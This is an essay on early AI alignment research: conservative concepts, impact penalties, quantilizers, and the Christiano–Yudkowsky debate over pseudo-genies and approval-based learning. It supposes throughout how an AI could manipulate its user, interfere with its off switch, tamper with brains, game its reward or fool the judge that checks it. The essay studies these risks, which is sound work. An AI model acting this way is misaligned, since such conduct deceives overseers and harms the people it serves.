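The main benefit of conservatism is protection from dangers that nobody thought to mention. Suppose you teach an AI to make burritos from five examples of burritos and five of other things. The simplest rule that separates them probably doesn't exclude poison. You could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the bad examples, but the AI might still use ricin or, if you ruled that out too, radioactive iodine. A conservative AI would make something very like the five good burritos, which happen not to be poisonous. For this to work, the AI has to judge similarity by the burritos themselves and not by pictures of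 them, since a poisoned burrito can look normal.

Yudkowsky applied the same idea to plans. A conservative planner would paint cars with ordinary paint and spray guns because that is how people paint cars. If an unusual step had big advantages, the planner could flag it and ask. Looking for unusual steps might also catch failures elsewhere in the design. If a loophole let through a plan to turn all reachable matter into pink cars, "take apart the stars for material" would still stand out as unusual.

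Even a narrow category can contain something terrible, and an AI that searches hard enough for the cheapest or fastest member may find it. Existing classifiers had a version of this problem, since the object that one rated most likely to be a screwdriver could be very strange. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure there was a natural boundary for an AI to learn between categories that were too simple and ones that were too narrow.

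### Changing as little else as possible

The low-impact approach depends on the hope that "big effect" is a much simpler idea than "bad effect". If it is, an AI can avoid big bad effects by avoiding big effects in general, without a complete account of what people care about.

In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky considered an AI that compares the outcome *o* of a plan π with the outcome if it follows π₀ and does nothing. It then subtracts a penalty from the plan's score:

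$$\text{penalty}(\pi) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[d(o_{\pi},\, o_{\pi_0})\right]$$

The function *d* measures the distance between two outcomes, perhaps by how far the atoms in one are from their places in the other. (Whether such a measure would notice a single death is another matter. Running over one pedestrian moves far fewer atoms than painting a billion cars, and Yudkowsky listed not harming bystanders as a separate requirement.)

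Defining *d* is hard. If you count how many things an action affects at all, every action affects everything, since even twitching a thumb sends out tiny gravitational ripples. Every plan then gets the same penalty, so the penalty no longer influences the choice. This is especially dangerous because an AI with a crude model of the world may not know about the ripples. It could behave well throughout testing, then learn more physics, after which the penalty would no longer restrain it.

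Measuring the *size* of the effects is of limited help because the weather is chaotic. Almost anything the AI does will eventually move most of the air molecules in the atmosphere, so moving them into a hurricane would add nothing to the measured size.

The measure may also reward the AI for hiding or cancelling the effects of its work. If you asked for a cure for cancer with as little impact as possible, the drop in deaths would count as a large change, so the AI could kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. An AI that painted your car could tamper with your brain so that you never noticed. It might also try to keep the rest of the universe from changing, as far as possible.

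Exempting everything that follows from the finished job would allow people to notice their pink cars, but if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, it would also allow them to spread. We can tell these effects apart because we like only the first. An AI that has to make the same distinction needs to understand our values, so it loses the advantage of not having to.

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had made some of the most detailed proposals for limiting an AI's impact. They suggested summarizing the world in a few features and measuring how much the AI changed them. Taylor and colleagues objected that an AI told to build a house with low impact might build it and then keep the owner out, because living there would affect the owner's life for years. They hoped to permit effects caused by the finished house and penalize the rest, but if the house later collapsed, that would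 also be an effect of the finished house, so it would be permitted too.

Armstrong also noticed a problem with comparing the plan to doing nothing. If two AIs have the same job, and either would take over when the other stopped, each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference, even though together they may change a great deal.

An imperfect measure could still help the AI decide what to ask. The AI would list the large effects it expected and let its operators check them. But asking questions brings a further risk, that the AI will manipulate the answers. Yudkowsky pointed out in *User manipulation* that an AI which takes orders will expect more success if the orders are easier, so by default it gains by influencing the person who gives them. A car-painting AI, for example, might persuade its user to count only the cars in one city.

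The abort button also depends on a good measure of impact. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky distinguished aborting from shutting down. Suppose the AI is painting cars with machines that copy themselves. Pressing the shutdown button stops the AI but not the machines. An AI with an abort button has to plan for interruption from the beginning and build the machines so that one command makes them all quietly destroy themselves, copies included. The half-finished job and the cleanup must together have very little impact.

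### Good enough

Even a low-impact AI may try too hard. If it pushes its side effects as close to zero as it can, it will search for every flaw in the definition of a side effect. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that gets the car painted, keeps the side effects fairly low, and then stops. It might never find the flaw, because it wouldn't be looking for the last tiny improvement.

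The 95 percent rule seems to provide this. An agent that accepts any good enough plan is a *satisficer*, and Bostrom had suggested building one. But the rule doesn't determine which good enough plan the agent picks. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, you ask for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent confidence, and the first plan the AI considers is to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan meets the request, so the AI may well carry it out.

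The satisficer might also build a maximizer. Writing a program that paints cars as relentlessly as possible could be less work than painting a billion cars, and it would very probably get them painted. The satisficer could then stop after a modest effort, while the program kept painting forever. Yudkowsky compared this to an intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. The satisficer could also rewrite itself as a maximizer. It will accept either a satisficer or a maximizer as its successor, so it may not stay a satisficer.

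### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed a formal alternative, the *quantilizer*, in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as one based on how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With *q* = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

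If *q* = 0.01 and a person might come up with any of 10,000 plans for painting the cars, all equally likely, the quantilizer picks one of the best 100. The probability of each of these rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so it becomes 100 times as likely. The other 9,900 plans have a probability of zero.

In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, and c(a) for the harm the action does, which is never negative. Then

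$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

If the person's plans would cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer's would cause one at most once in 10,000 times. The proposal's most attractive feature is that the designers don't need to know what the disaster is. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

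The bound also limits how often a quantilizer will build a maximizer, whereas a satisficer has no such limit. If a person would build a maximizer one time in a billion, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in ten million.

A suitable γ is hard to find, though, because random actions from it have to be safe while actions from its top 1 percent have to be good enough to do the job. Suppose only one in a million of the person's plans would really get every car painted. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer then succeeds at most one time in 10,000. Making success likely would require lowering *q* to about one in a million, and the bound would then allow a million times the original harm. This is awkward for a genie that has to perform a pivotal act, since an ordinary person's plans almost never achieve anything like that.

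The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If the quantilizer chooses twice with *q* = 0.01, a particular pair of actions can become 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as likely, and after three choices the factor can reach a million. This matters when individually harmless actions are harmful in combination. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. A quantilizer can multiply the harm without multiplying the good, even if the two cancel out on average among ordinary actions.

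### What remained open

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues still listed conservative concepts, impact measures and mild optimization as open problems. They called mild optimization a wide-open field and proposed testing it in video games with deliberate bugs, to see which AIs could score well without exploiting the bugs. Existing methods for flagging ambiguity mostly assumed either very simple concepts or new cases that resembled the training examples. The known ways of stopping an AI from interfering with its own off switch had major shortcomings.

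Quantilizers haven't advanced very far toward practical use. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes them as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build. An article in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, also calls training one an open problem.

Some common techniques resemble quantilization. If you draw 100 answers from a language model and keep the best, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. But the bound is only reassuring if the model's ordinary answers are safe, and searching as hard as *q* = 0.000001 allows would take about a million draws. Companies that train language models on human ratings also commonly penalize them for drifting too far from the original model. That penalty limits the average drift, not how much more likely each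 action can become, so a rare and terrible action could still become much more likely.

Impact measures have another problem in trained systems. Engineers can subtract a penalty for impact from the reward, but the reward only determines which behavior training strengthens. The system may learn to avoid the particular side effects that were penalized in training without learning to limit its impact in new situations. So even with a perfect formula for low impact, engineers would still need to make the system learn to keep its impact low in general, and Christiano thought work should begin with that problem.

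## Can a safe genie's human instructions be replaced by predictions?

A genie takes orders from people, asks them what they meant by a word like "car", reports the large side effects it expects, and waits while they decide what to do next. In December 2015, in the thread beneath Arbital's page on genies, Christiano asked whether the machine could predict their answers instead. He thought anyone who had a safe genie could convert it into an act-based agent this way.

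### Where do the orders come from?

Christiano had begun by counting his own act-based agents as genies, because both designs rely on people to find good short-term strategies. When Yudkowsky disagreed, Christiano narrowed the difference to whether the programmers supply the short-term objective or the AI learns which objective they would have supplied. In both cases, the objective comes from people, as do preferences about how to do the job, such as how cautious to be. A genie asks people for these things, while an act-based agent predicts what a person would say if asked. To Christiano, the genie's only advantage seemed to be that it makes no prediction errors about people.

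He thought this advantage added little safety relative to the human labor it required, and he expected most wrong guesses to be harmless if the people involved behaved responsibly. To make the comparison clearer, he proposed turning a genie into the act-based agent that most resembled it, which he called a *pseudo-genie*.

### How the pseudo-genie works

Start with a genie that behaves safely when people supervise it. Leave it alone except at the points where it would consult a human or give one a chance to intervene. There, it does the following:

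1. It reaches a question for its owner, such as whether to paint the cars in a museum.
2. With a small probability, it really asks her.
3. It predicts what she would say if asked.
4. It carries on as if she had said it.

Christiano describes the same mechanism in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, where the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001 percent of the time. At that rate, a machine that makes a million decisions a day asks about ten questions a day. The owner can answer long after the decision, because the machine acts on its prediction even when the coin comes up heads. (In the first version in the thread, the machine obeyed the person it had called. At such low odds this hardly matters.)

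The machine still needs some real answers, because they give it something definite to predict. It can't foresee the coin, so the question of what she will say if it comes up heads has a right answer, which people can sometimes check. Her answers are also training data, and giving them keeps her in practice. A sophisticated system might need very few, because it could infer a lot from each one, just as someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess how the speaker would feel about a plan that involves dropping them.

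The owner, like an approval-directed agent's overseer, can spend hours on each question because she has few to answer. Christiano suggested that even a democracy could fill her role, though with a few practical difficulties. He thought that if the predictor were good enough, the predicted human might do better than a real one who has to answer immediately.

The pseudo-genie helps clarify which agents count as act-based. The part that supplies its orders is an imitation learner, which Yudkowsky's page *Imitation-based agent* calls an archetypal act-based agent. The genie's makers built the part that carries the orders out. If they designed its restraint by hand, much of its behavior doesn't come from anyone's preferences about its actions, and the original genie isn't really act-based. If it learned its restraint from its users, it differs from an act-based agent mainly in asking a human for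 instructions.

### What does a burrito require?

Christiano doubted that a machine could carry out orders well unless it could predict its user about equally well. To follow an instruction to avoid harm, for instance, it would have to predict what the user would call harm. He saw little hope of formulating such an instruction directly.

Christiano wrote that the genie's only advantage was avoiding prediction errors about people. Yudkowsky began his reply with "Well, YES" and called this an enormous advantage. A conservative, low-impact genie asked for a burrito has to know what a burrito is and how to make one without disturbing much else. It doesn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making a burrito is truly the right thing to do. Yudkowsky thought the genie's job was plausibly a lot easier than fully predicting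 humans, though still not easy.

Yudkowsky suspected Christiano of treating everything labelled "predicting humans" as equally difficult because it was all supervised learning, but admitted that this was probably a strawman. Christiano confirmed that it was, saying that machines could already make some predictions about people but wouldn't manage others until humans were obsolete. He also apologized for paraphrasing low impact as "do no harm", which may have been unfairly ambitious, but remained skeptical that low impact was an easier problem.

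The burrito example seems a better argument against an agent that learns everything from people than against the pseudo-genie. A pseudo-genie made from a low-impact genie is still low-impact, and differs only in getting predicted answers to its questions instead of real ones. But a well-designed genie asks questions when its own simple rules don't cover a case, so the questions the predictor has to answer are likely to be hard.

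Some genies couldn't make these predictions. Arbital describes a *behaviorist genie*, which understands materials and technology but is prevented by its makers from modelling minds in much detail, partly so that it can't manipulate them. It could perhaps invent a machine that paints cars, but it couldn't predict what its owner would say about the museum. Its makers could turn it into a pseudo-genie only by removing the restriction they were relying on for safety. Christiano commented that this design was so unlikely to become relevant that he wouldn't think about it until he ran out of urgent problems.

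The two men also differed over what a person contributes. Christiano argued that a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to involve actual people. An early AI might have one, because people are better than it at some things, especially reasoning about other people. But the person would then be contributing an ability, rather than the goals that people supply in most discussions of AI control.

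Yudkowsky replied that people also have preferable settings on "reflectively consistent degrees of freedom". These are matters that intelligence alone doesn't settle, so two very capable minds could resolve them differently and each be content with its answer. His examples include basic values, reluctance to give in to blackmail, and resistance to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone justifies a demand by citing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A machine could be superb at well-specified problems and still have the wrong settings, which would be a serious problem if it had to come up with its own orders. The pseudo-genie is an attempt to avoid this problem, since it only has to predict a person who has the right settings.

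### Would this already solve the whole problem?

Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky really thought a pseudo-genie would predict its user giving an order that led to the user's own death. Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" With early genies, he worried about errors quite unlike those a sophisticated person makes about someone else. His deeper objection, which concerned later genies, was that Christiano hadn't shown that his approval-based proposal had reached the point where anything that kills you *is* a prediction error.

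Yudkowsky said that if somebody could write down a design that does useful, pivotal things and never kills you unless it gets a fact wrong, it would be a full solution in principle to *Friendly AI*, his name for the problem of making a powerful AI that is good for people. Accurate predictions don't normally make an AI safe. An AI that wants as many smiling faces as possible, for example, becomes more dangerous as its predictions improve. With such a design, prediction errors would be the only danger left, so every improvement in prediction would make the AI safer, and ordinary progress in machine learning would solve much of the remaining problem.

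Yudkowsky described how an approval-directed agent might kill its overseer even if it correctly predicted what he would approve. The agent searches through proposals, finds one that the overseer would approve by mistake, and carries it out, which kills him. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that some extra feature of the design prevents this, and the two to go back and forth for a while. If Christiano ever presented a fully specified design, Yudkowsky expected to conclude that it killed the operator, and expected Christiano to disagree.

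Whether this objection applies to an agent depends on what the agent searches for. Ryan Carey made the related point, in a comment on Christiano's Arbital article about act-based agents, that if you draw actions from the range of things people actually do, those near the good ones may well be good too, but if you optimize, you probably still get edge instantiation. A pseudo-genie that predicts its owner's next order, such as "now do the cars in Ohio", isn't searching for an order that would score well. But the genie inside it may search for a plan to carry out that order, and a correct prediction that the owner would accept the plan doesn't make the plan safe.

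In that case, though, the real owner would have accepted the same plan from the real genie, so the original design was already unsafe. Christiano assumed a genie that was safe with human involvement, and argued only that you could then remove most of that involvement.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

He restated the argument as two claims. The *weak claim* is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also fail catastrophically. The *strong claim* is that, assuming the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong or the real genie would also fail catastrophically.

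Christiano thought the weak claim was obvious. The genie and the pseudo-genie behave identically until the first question. If the pseudo-genie predicts the answer correctly, it does what the genie does next, so both reach the second question in the same situation. The same is true at every later question. Their behavior can differ only after a wrong prediction, so until then the pseudo-genie can't cause a catastrophe that the genie would have avoided.

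This is only partly reassuring, because even the best possible predictor is sometimes wrong. Christiano acknowledged this but hoped that very powerful systems would be accurate in the situations that actually arose. The strong claim matters more in practice because, if it is true, the pseudo-genie's makers can tolerate many small misjudgments of what its owner wants and only have to prevent blunders that any person would recognize.

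He mentioned one exception. The AI might come to believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the human. It would then predict the superintelligence's answers, which would look absurd to everyone else. Christiano set this difficulty aside for the moment and offered to declare agreement if Yudkowsky accepted the rest.

### Ten barrels

In a reply on 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) asked who decides that a prediction is obviously wrong. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the human shouts that red is nothing like white.

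The human would see this as a glaring mistake, but "red" was a reasonable prediction from the data the AI had. Yudkowsky meant the barrels to represent the philosophical degrees of freedom he had mentioned earlier. A person's answers to nine of them may not determine her answer to the tenth. For example, an AI might watch its owner make sensible decisions about money for years without learning how she would respond to a blackmailer.

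So the strong claim holds only if "obviously wrong" means obvious to a human. In that sense, it gives the AI's makers little protection, because the data may contain no sign that the AI is about to blunder. Yudkowsky wanted to keep people involved precisely because he thought this gap might appear in some critical new case. Christiano admitted that the prediction problem "almost but not quite" avoided these degrees of freedom. Predictions still depend on the predictor's *prior*, its assumptions before it sees any data, and two predictors with different priors may disagree about the tenth barrel after seeing the same nine.

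Christiano gives a partial answer in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Yudkowsky's AI sees all its examples first and encounters the unusual barrel afterwards. Suppose people instead check a random sample of the AI's decisions as it makes them, and the AI can't predict which ones they will check. Then the checked cases can't differ noticeably from the unchecked ones, so an AI that behaves well on the checked cases should behave well on the rest. If a tenth of all barrels hold white balls, there is only about a 0.5 percent chance that 50 random checks will include none of them.

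This is close to an ordinary way of training machines. Dai (2019) drew the same connection for a type of question-answering AI in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

But random checks protect you against common surprises much better than against rare ones. Suppose one barrel in a million holds white balls, and a mistake about it is fatal. Christiano's coin gives a 0.001 percent (1 in 100,000) chance of checking that barrel, so the machine will almost certainly have to guess.

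In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano imagined very good predictors that answer many questions each day, of which people have time to check only a few. He asked whether the predictors' output could identify the questions most important to check, and hoped this would quickly reveal serious or consistent errors. In the long run, it might also help people invent troublesome questions before a mistake about them could be catastrophic. In the barrel example, the machine would have to recognize that the tenth barrel might be different. Yudkowsky wanted much the same ability in a genie that flags ambiguous concepts, so removing the human may require solving one of the genie's own open problems.

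### Questions that nobody remembers answering

Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim only "so long as nothing goes wrong", and his qualifications reveal a gap in the side-by-side argument. By the hundredth question, the genie's owner has answered 99 others, but the pseudo-genie's owner probably hasn't, so she may answer differently.

Suppose the machine asks for slightly more land each week to store its paint. By the sixtieth request, an owner who had dealt with all of them might become suspicious, but one who was hearing about the project for the first time would see a modest request and agree to it. The pseudo-genie may predict the second owner's answer perfectly and still do something the genie wouldn't have done.

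It could instead predict the answer of an owner who had lived through all the earlier rounds, but no such owner exists, so nobody could phone her to check the prediction. It could also give the real owner a record of the earlier questions and predicted answers. Christiano's design supplies the relevant context, and he had noted that people would need to instruct a pseudo-genie slightly differently. A record might be enough for many decisions, though reading that she would have approved 59 requests is not quite the same as having watched the paint pile up.

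The questions might also change. Yudkowsky accepted the replacement only if the pseudo-genie's messages to its human matched the genie's and created no new opportunities to maximize the operator's response. A real owner would tire of hearing the same question reworded, but a badly built pseudo-genie could try a thousand wordings on its model of her and use the one that got a yes.

He added that the claim holds only if you don't count *mindcrime*, meaning wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computer, as a catastrophe. A sufficiently detailed model of the owner might be conscious, in which case the machine would be creating people to answer its questions.

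### The objection that never comes

Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagined a genie that submits its work to its owner for ten checks from different angles. She might miss a problem on any one check but normally catches it on at least one. If, for illustration, she has a 40 percent chance of catching it on each check and the checks are independent, she catches it at least once with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 percent. But she is more likely than not to miss it on any particular check, so a machine that always predicts her most likely response predicts ten misses, even though each prediction looks reasonable on its own.

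Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely. Missed checks tend to occur together, so if the pseudo-genie could fail this way, the real genie would probably fail somewhere too. He was more worried about an important remark that a human would make in at least 1 out of 100 rounds of commands. It is reasonable to predict that the human won't make the remark in any single round, but if it never appears in 100 rounds, the result is catastrophic.

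His comment doesn't specify how the rounds are related. As a simplification that he didn't make, suppose the remark is an objection, and that she raises it with a probability of 1 percent in each round, independently of the others. The chance that she objects at least once in 100 rounds is then

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63 percent. A predictor that always outputs the likeliest response is right in 99 percent of rounds and never objects, whether there are 100 rounds or a million.

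One fix is to have the predictor draw each response at random from the correct distribution. It then outputs an objection in 1 percent of rounds instead of never. If the rounds are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of objecting at least once, the same as the owner.

Matching how often the owner objects doesn't ensure that the machine objects to the right plan. Perhaps she objects 1 percent of the time because one kind of plan, which she always rejects, turns up once in every 100 rounds. A predictor that has learned how often she objects, but not why, has a 63 percent chance of objecting at least once in those 100 rounds, but only a 1 percent chance of objecting to the plan she would reject.

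The owner's rounds may not be independent either. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that if she hadn't made the remark by the hundredth round, she would be very likely to make it then, so omitting it would be a large and noticeable error. That is true if the predictor models how her concern builds up. A system with only partial coverage of human behavior might get the average rate right but miss the build-up. It would omit the remark from 37 percent of hundred-round runs, while she would almost never go that long without making it. There may also be no final round at which omitting the remark becomes a clear mistake, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds.

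Sampling also has a drawback, because it reproduces the owner's rare bad decisions. If she would give a disastrous order once in a million times, an accurate sampler will do so just as often, and it may issue a million orders in a day.

Christiano had suggested something earlier in the thread that might work better than either method. He thought engineers could train a classifier to recognize instructions that had a 1 percent chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the human. He expected it to catch most of the instructions she would object to, and the machine could ask her about the ones it flagged. This would help a lot if her objections were concentrated in a few recognizable cases. If the 1 percent chance were spread evenly over every round, the classifier would flag every round and she would have to answer each time. Christiano also warned that something might go wrong if the machine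 optimized its plans to get past the classifier, which he thought should never happen.

### How close did they come to agreeing?

Yudkowsky concluded that he and Christiano probably mostly agreed on the weak claim. He thought that if a genie could reliably predict all the orders it received, and its makers could know this, converting it would take much less effort and insight than building it had. But he didn't expect most genies worth building to predict people that well at the most critical moments.

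Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks genies by how well they understand their users. If you tell the simplest kind to cure a cancer, you may have to veto plans that remove the tumor and kill the patient. A more advanced genie knows that people care about health, so it reaches an acceptable plan with fewer questions. A still more advanced one can notice that you might change your mind if you knew another fact. The page recommends that it warn you, rather than act on its prediction of what you would have told it, unless its makers trust its model of you a great deal. A pseudo-genie acts on such predictions nearly all the time.

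The same page warns that users may be tempted to stop checking once the genie guesses correctly 99 percent of the time, rather than waiting for 99.999999 percent. A machine with 100 questions a day would guess wrong about once a day at the lower accuracy and about once every 2,700 years at the higher. Christiano was relying on most of the daily mistakes being harmless.

Yudkowsky was also willing to call "good enough prediction" a well-specified problem, as long as the predictions had to be accurate and not just reasonable given the data. He thought complete coverage might be possible if the AI could examine a programmer's brain at the molecular level and commit some mindcrime. This was a limited concession, because both men were arguing about what to build first, and a machine that can do that is probably much more advanced than the first genie anybody would build.

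In his last comment, Christiano said he didn't care much about removing the human for its own sake. He had called it "one step of ten" in the act-based approach, and wanted to establish it before going on to the others. Yudkowsky had suggested that their real disagreement was over how easily a small flaw becomes fatal, and compared building a safe AI to building a space shuttle, which one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy. Christiano agreed that they gave different odds of disaster, but thought most of their practical disagreements came from different approaches to research.

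## Is learning from human approval enough to keep a task bounded?

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's different approaches to research became clearer in the spring of 2016, when Christiano commented on Arbital about Yudkowsky's list of requirements for the pink-cars task. He explained that an act-based agent would take the order "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would judge a step partly by whether it helps get the cars painted. She would also consider most of the items on Yudkowsky's list, such as side effects and poisonous paint.

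Suppose the agent considers building a painting machine that copies itself. The machine would paint a lot of cars, which counts in its favor, but the user would realize that the copies might keep spreading after the last car was pink. The agent predicts that she would reject the machine, so it doesn't build one. Because the user wants the task to stay bounded, the agent keeps it bounded without needing a formula for impact or a rule about machines that copy themselves.

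Christiano had already applied this reasoning to one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that considers taking apart its user's brain to learn everything in it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, he wrote that it "doesn't take a genius" to see that the user won't approve. But he admitted that this doesn't explain how a machine should reason about its own possible flaws. His approach leaves that problem to the overseer.

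Restraint learned from human approval works only if the user would recognize a bad step and the agent can predict that she would. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards that would still hold if either condition failed.

### Four reasons to start with learning

Christiano didn't rule out designing some safeguards by hand, but he thought researchers should first restate every item on the list as something a system could learn, then work on the parts that looked both important and hard to learn. They might solve some of those parts themselves, or speed up the kinds of machine learning that would help. Starting with hand-made solutions seemed weird to him for four reasons.

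Christiano argued that nobody knew which safeguards would be hard to learn. If a system can easily learn that people object to large side effects, there is little need for a formula that defines such effects. He knew that he and Yudkowsky each thought the other was wrong about how hard the learning would be, but he hoped they could agree that it was an empirical question.

Restating the problems also makes them more precise. People could debate what counts as a side effect for years. But if a person marks an agent down for causing side effects, then getting the agent a higher score is a technical problem, and researchers can tell whether they are making progress. (Precision isn't enough, though. Finn's robot, which held a block where it only looked as if it were in the slot, had a precise objective and met it.)

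Christiano's third reason was that later researchers would have more powerful learning systems and cleverer algorithms, so problems that learning might solve could wait for them. He thought people in 2016 should look for the problems that learning can't solve, which may need philosophical work.

Finally, hand-coding had a poor track record compared with learning. Christiano thought, for example, that agents should now learn even how to reason about probabilities, and that probability theory was increasingly a tool for analyzing learning systems rather than a part to build into them.

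This last argument has held up as a claim about ability, since today's most capable systems learned nearly all their skills. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because the track record of learning comes mostly from tasks like recognizing objects or winning games, where doing the job too thoroughly isn't the main danger.

### Would anyone find out in time?

Leaving problems to later researchers makes sense only if they will have time to solve them, and Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about whether they would. He worried that his disagreement with Christiano might not become testable before what he called the mission-critical stage, when a failure could be fatal.

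He imagined how the two of them might react to experiments in which simple learning systems misbehaved. Christiano might say that the problem would disappear once the systems got better at prediction, and Yudkowsky would answer that even if this was right, the world might end before then.

If small models seemed to learn a safeguard perfectly, Yudkowsky would say this was because the test problems were the same as the training problems. Christiano might reply that a superhuman system would face bigger differences between training and use, but would also generalize across them better. To Yudkowsky, that was the most important assumption, and the experiment wouldn't have tested it.

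So each of them had a reason to discount results that favored the other. Taylor and colleagues give an example that supports Yudkowsky's worry about early successes. Suppose a system learns to play a video game by trying to maximize its score. A weak system may have no better way to score than to play as the designers intended, while a stronger one may find a glitch worth more points and stop playing properly. Testing the weak system wouldn't have revealed the problem.

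For this reason, they considered a safeguard unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or being unable to think of a particular strategy. This standard is hard to meet with learned restraint, and it is also hard to meet with designed restraint, because a formula for low impact could have a flaw that only a stronger system would find.

Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano also disagreed about how important it is to understand such a system in the abstract before using it, and how likely people are to "die like squirrels" if they don't. But he wasn't against trying both approaches in parallel. They still argued, using the example of a burrito, about whether the designed safeguards would add anything if learning went well.

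### Who decides what a burrito is?

Conservative concepts, one of the safeguards on Yudkowsky's list, were meant to let an AI make a safe burrito after seeing a few good examples, without anyone listing every poison. Christiano asked whether the point was that this would be easier than having the AI imitate how people make burritos. He thought that was a valid goal, but he would have tried to make imitation work first.

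He also suggested a more standard way to handle the examples. The AI would assign probabilities to many hypotheses about what "burrito" means and make whatever was most likely to be a burrito, which isn't the same as making the most burrito-like thing possible.

A reply beneath Yudkowsky's list described how Christiano's method might go wrong. Suppose the good examples are fresh burritos and some of the bad ones are stale. To maximize the probability that its product counts as a burrito, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and then keep going past anything people would recognize as fresh. Or it might learn how people classify burritos and produce a weird object whose appearance makes them certain it is one. An AI that considered enough hypotheses might avoid this, since one of them could be that something can be too fresh to count as a burrito. But with systems only slightly beyond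 human ability, it might be easier to build in conservatism directly.

Beneath the page on conservative concepts on Arbital, commenters asked whether conservatism was anything more than an ordinary classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. One of them proposed training a classifier to minimize

$$100(1-\lambda)\,FP + (1-\lambda)\,FN + \lambda R$$

Here FP is the rate at which the classifier accepts things that aren't burritos, FN is the rate at which it rejects real ones, and λ is the weight on R, a penalty for complicated rules. Accepting 1 percent of the non-burritos is penalized as heavily as rejecting every real burrito, which strongly favors a strict classifier.

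If penalizing false positives more heavily were enough, conservatism would be an ordinary learning problem, as Christiano hoped. But training can penalize only the false positives that occur in its examples. If none of the examples contains ricin, a rule that accepts ricin gets no penalty for doing so, even if each false positive counts 100 times as much.

On 19 March, Christiano (2016) distinguished two versions of the burrito problem in *It seems critical to distin*, a comment that Arbital titled with its opening words. In one, the AI has to extend the concept "burrito" to new cases in the way people intended, using only the examples. He felt hopeless about this version. He said his reasons weren't very straightforward and didn't spell them out, but Yudkowsky's ten barrels suggest one, which is that the examples may not determine how to classify the next case.

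In the other version, people have a process they can run to decide whether something is a burrito. A burrito is defined as whatever this process would accept given enough time, and the AI only has to avoid mistakes about what the process would accept. Christiano was much more hopeful about this version. Suppose "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, as Yudkowsky's proposal needs it to be. An AI that learns it can make things that are definitely burritos and will be rewarded for them. If a familiar recipe passes 999 times in 1,000 and a strange one passes 900 times, an AI that is trying to pass will use the familiar recipe. Nobody has to design a conservative boundary, because the reward already favors caution.

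Christiano accepted that building a good enough judge would require solving several big research problems, and he thought Yudkowsky's doubts about building one were defensible. He was less sympathetic to the worry that the AI would make dangerous mistakes even with a good judge. He thought there was a strong case for leaving that problem to the learning algorithm, perhaps with help from techniques for noticing ambiguity.

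Yudkowsky was puzzled, because generalizing cautiously from a few burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal standard for burritos. The standard would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power, and it would probably require a theory of what idealized people would advise. Christiano seemed to him to be claiming something like "predicting a top Go professional's moves is easier than playing at that level", which struck him as clearly false. He said he had probably misunderstood.

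He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a tamper-proof machine that rates burritos. The AI might seize control of the reward, or use a poison the machine's builders didn't know about.

A problem on Yudkowsky's list helps explain his concern. One user holds strawberries and other objects up to a webcam, and a second user in the control room presses a button for the strawberries. The AI might learn what a strawberry is or what makes the second user press the button, since both fit the examples. If it learned the latter, it could study her psychology to find ways to make her press the button without a strawberry. Yudkowsky called this the problem of getting an AI to "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". One possible solution was to force the AI's concept to link the object to the button without going through the person who presses it.

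In Christiano's version, by contrast, the judge's verdict defines success. This avoids the problem of inferring a concept from examples, but safety then depends on the AI being unable to fool the judge.

### How strong must the judge be?

Christiano replied that the key question was whether the judge had to be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the producer, the AI that makes the burrito. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge seemed hard to build. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but he was not sure.

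The case for a modest advantage resembles his earlier argument that an overseer needs to know only as much as the agent. A judge doesn't need to know about every poison. A producer that has never heard of ricin can't choose it *because* the judge will miss it. It might still poison somebody by accident, as a human cook might, but that is much less likely than a poisoning by a producer that searches for poisons the judge will miss.

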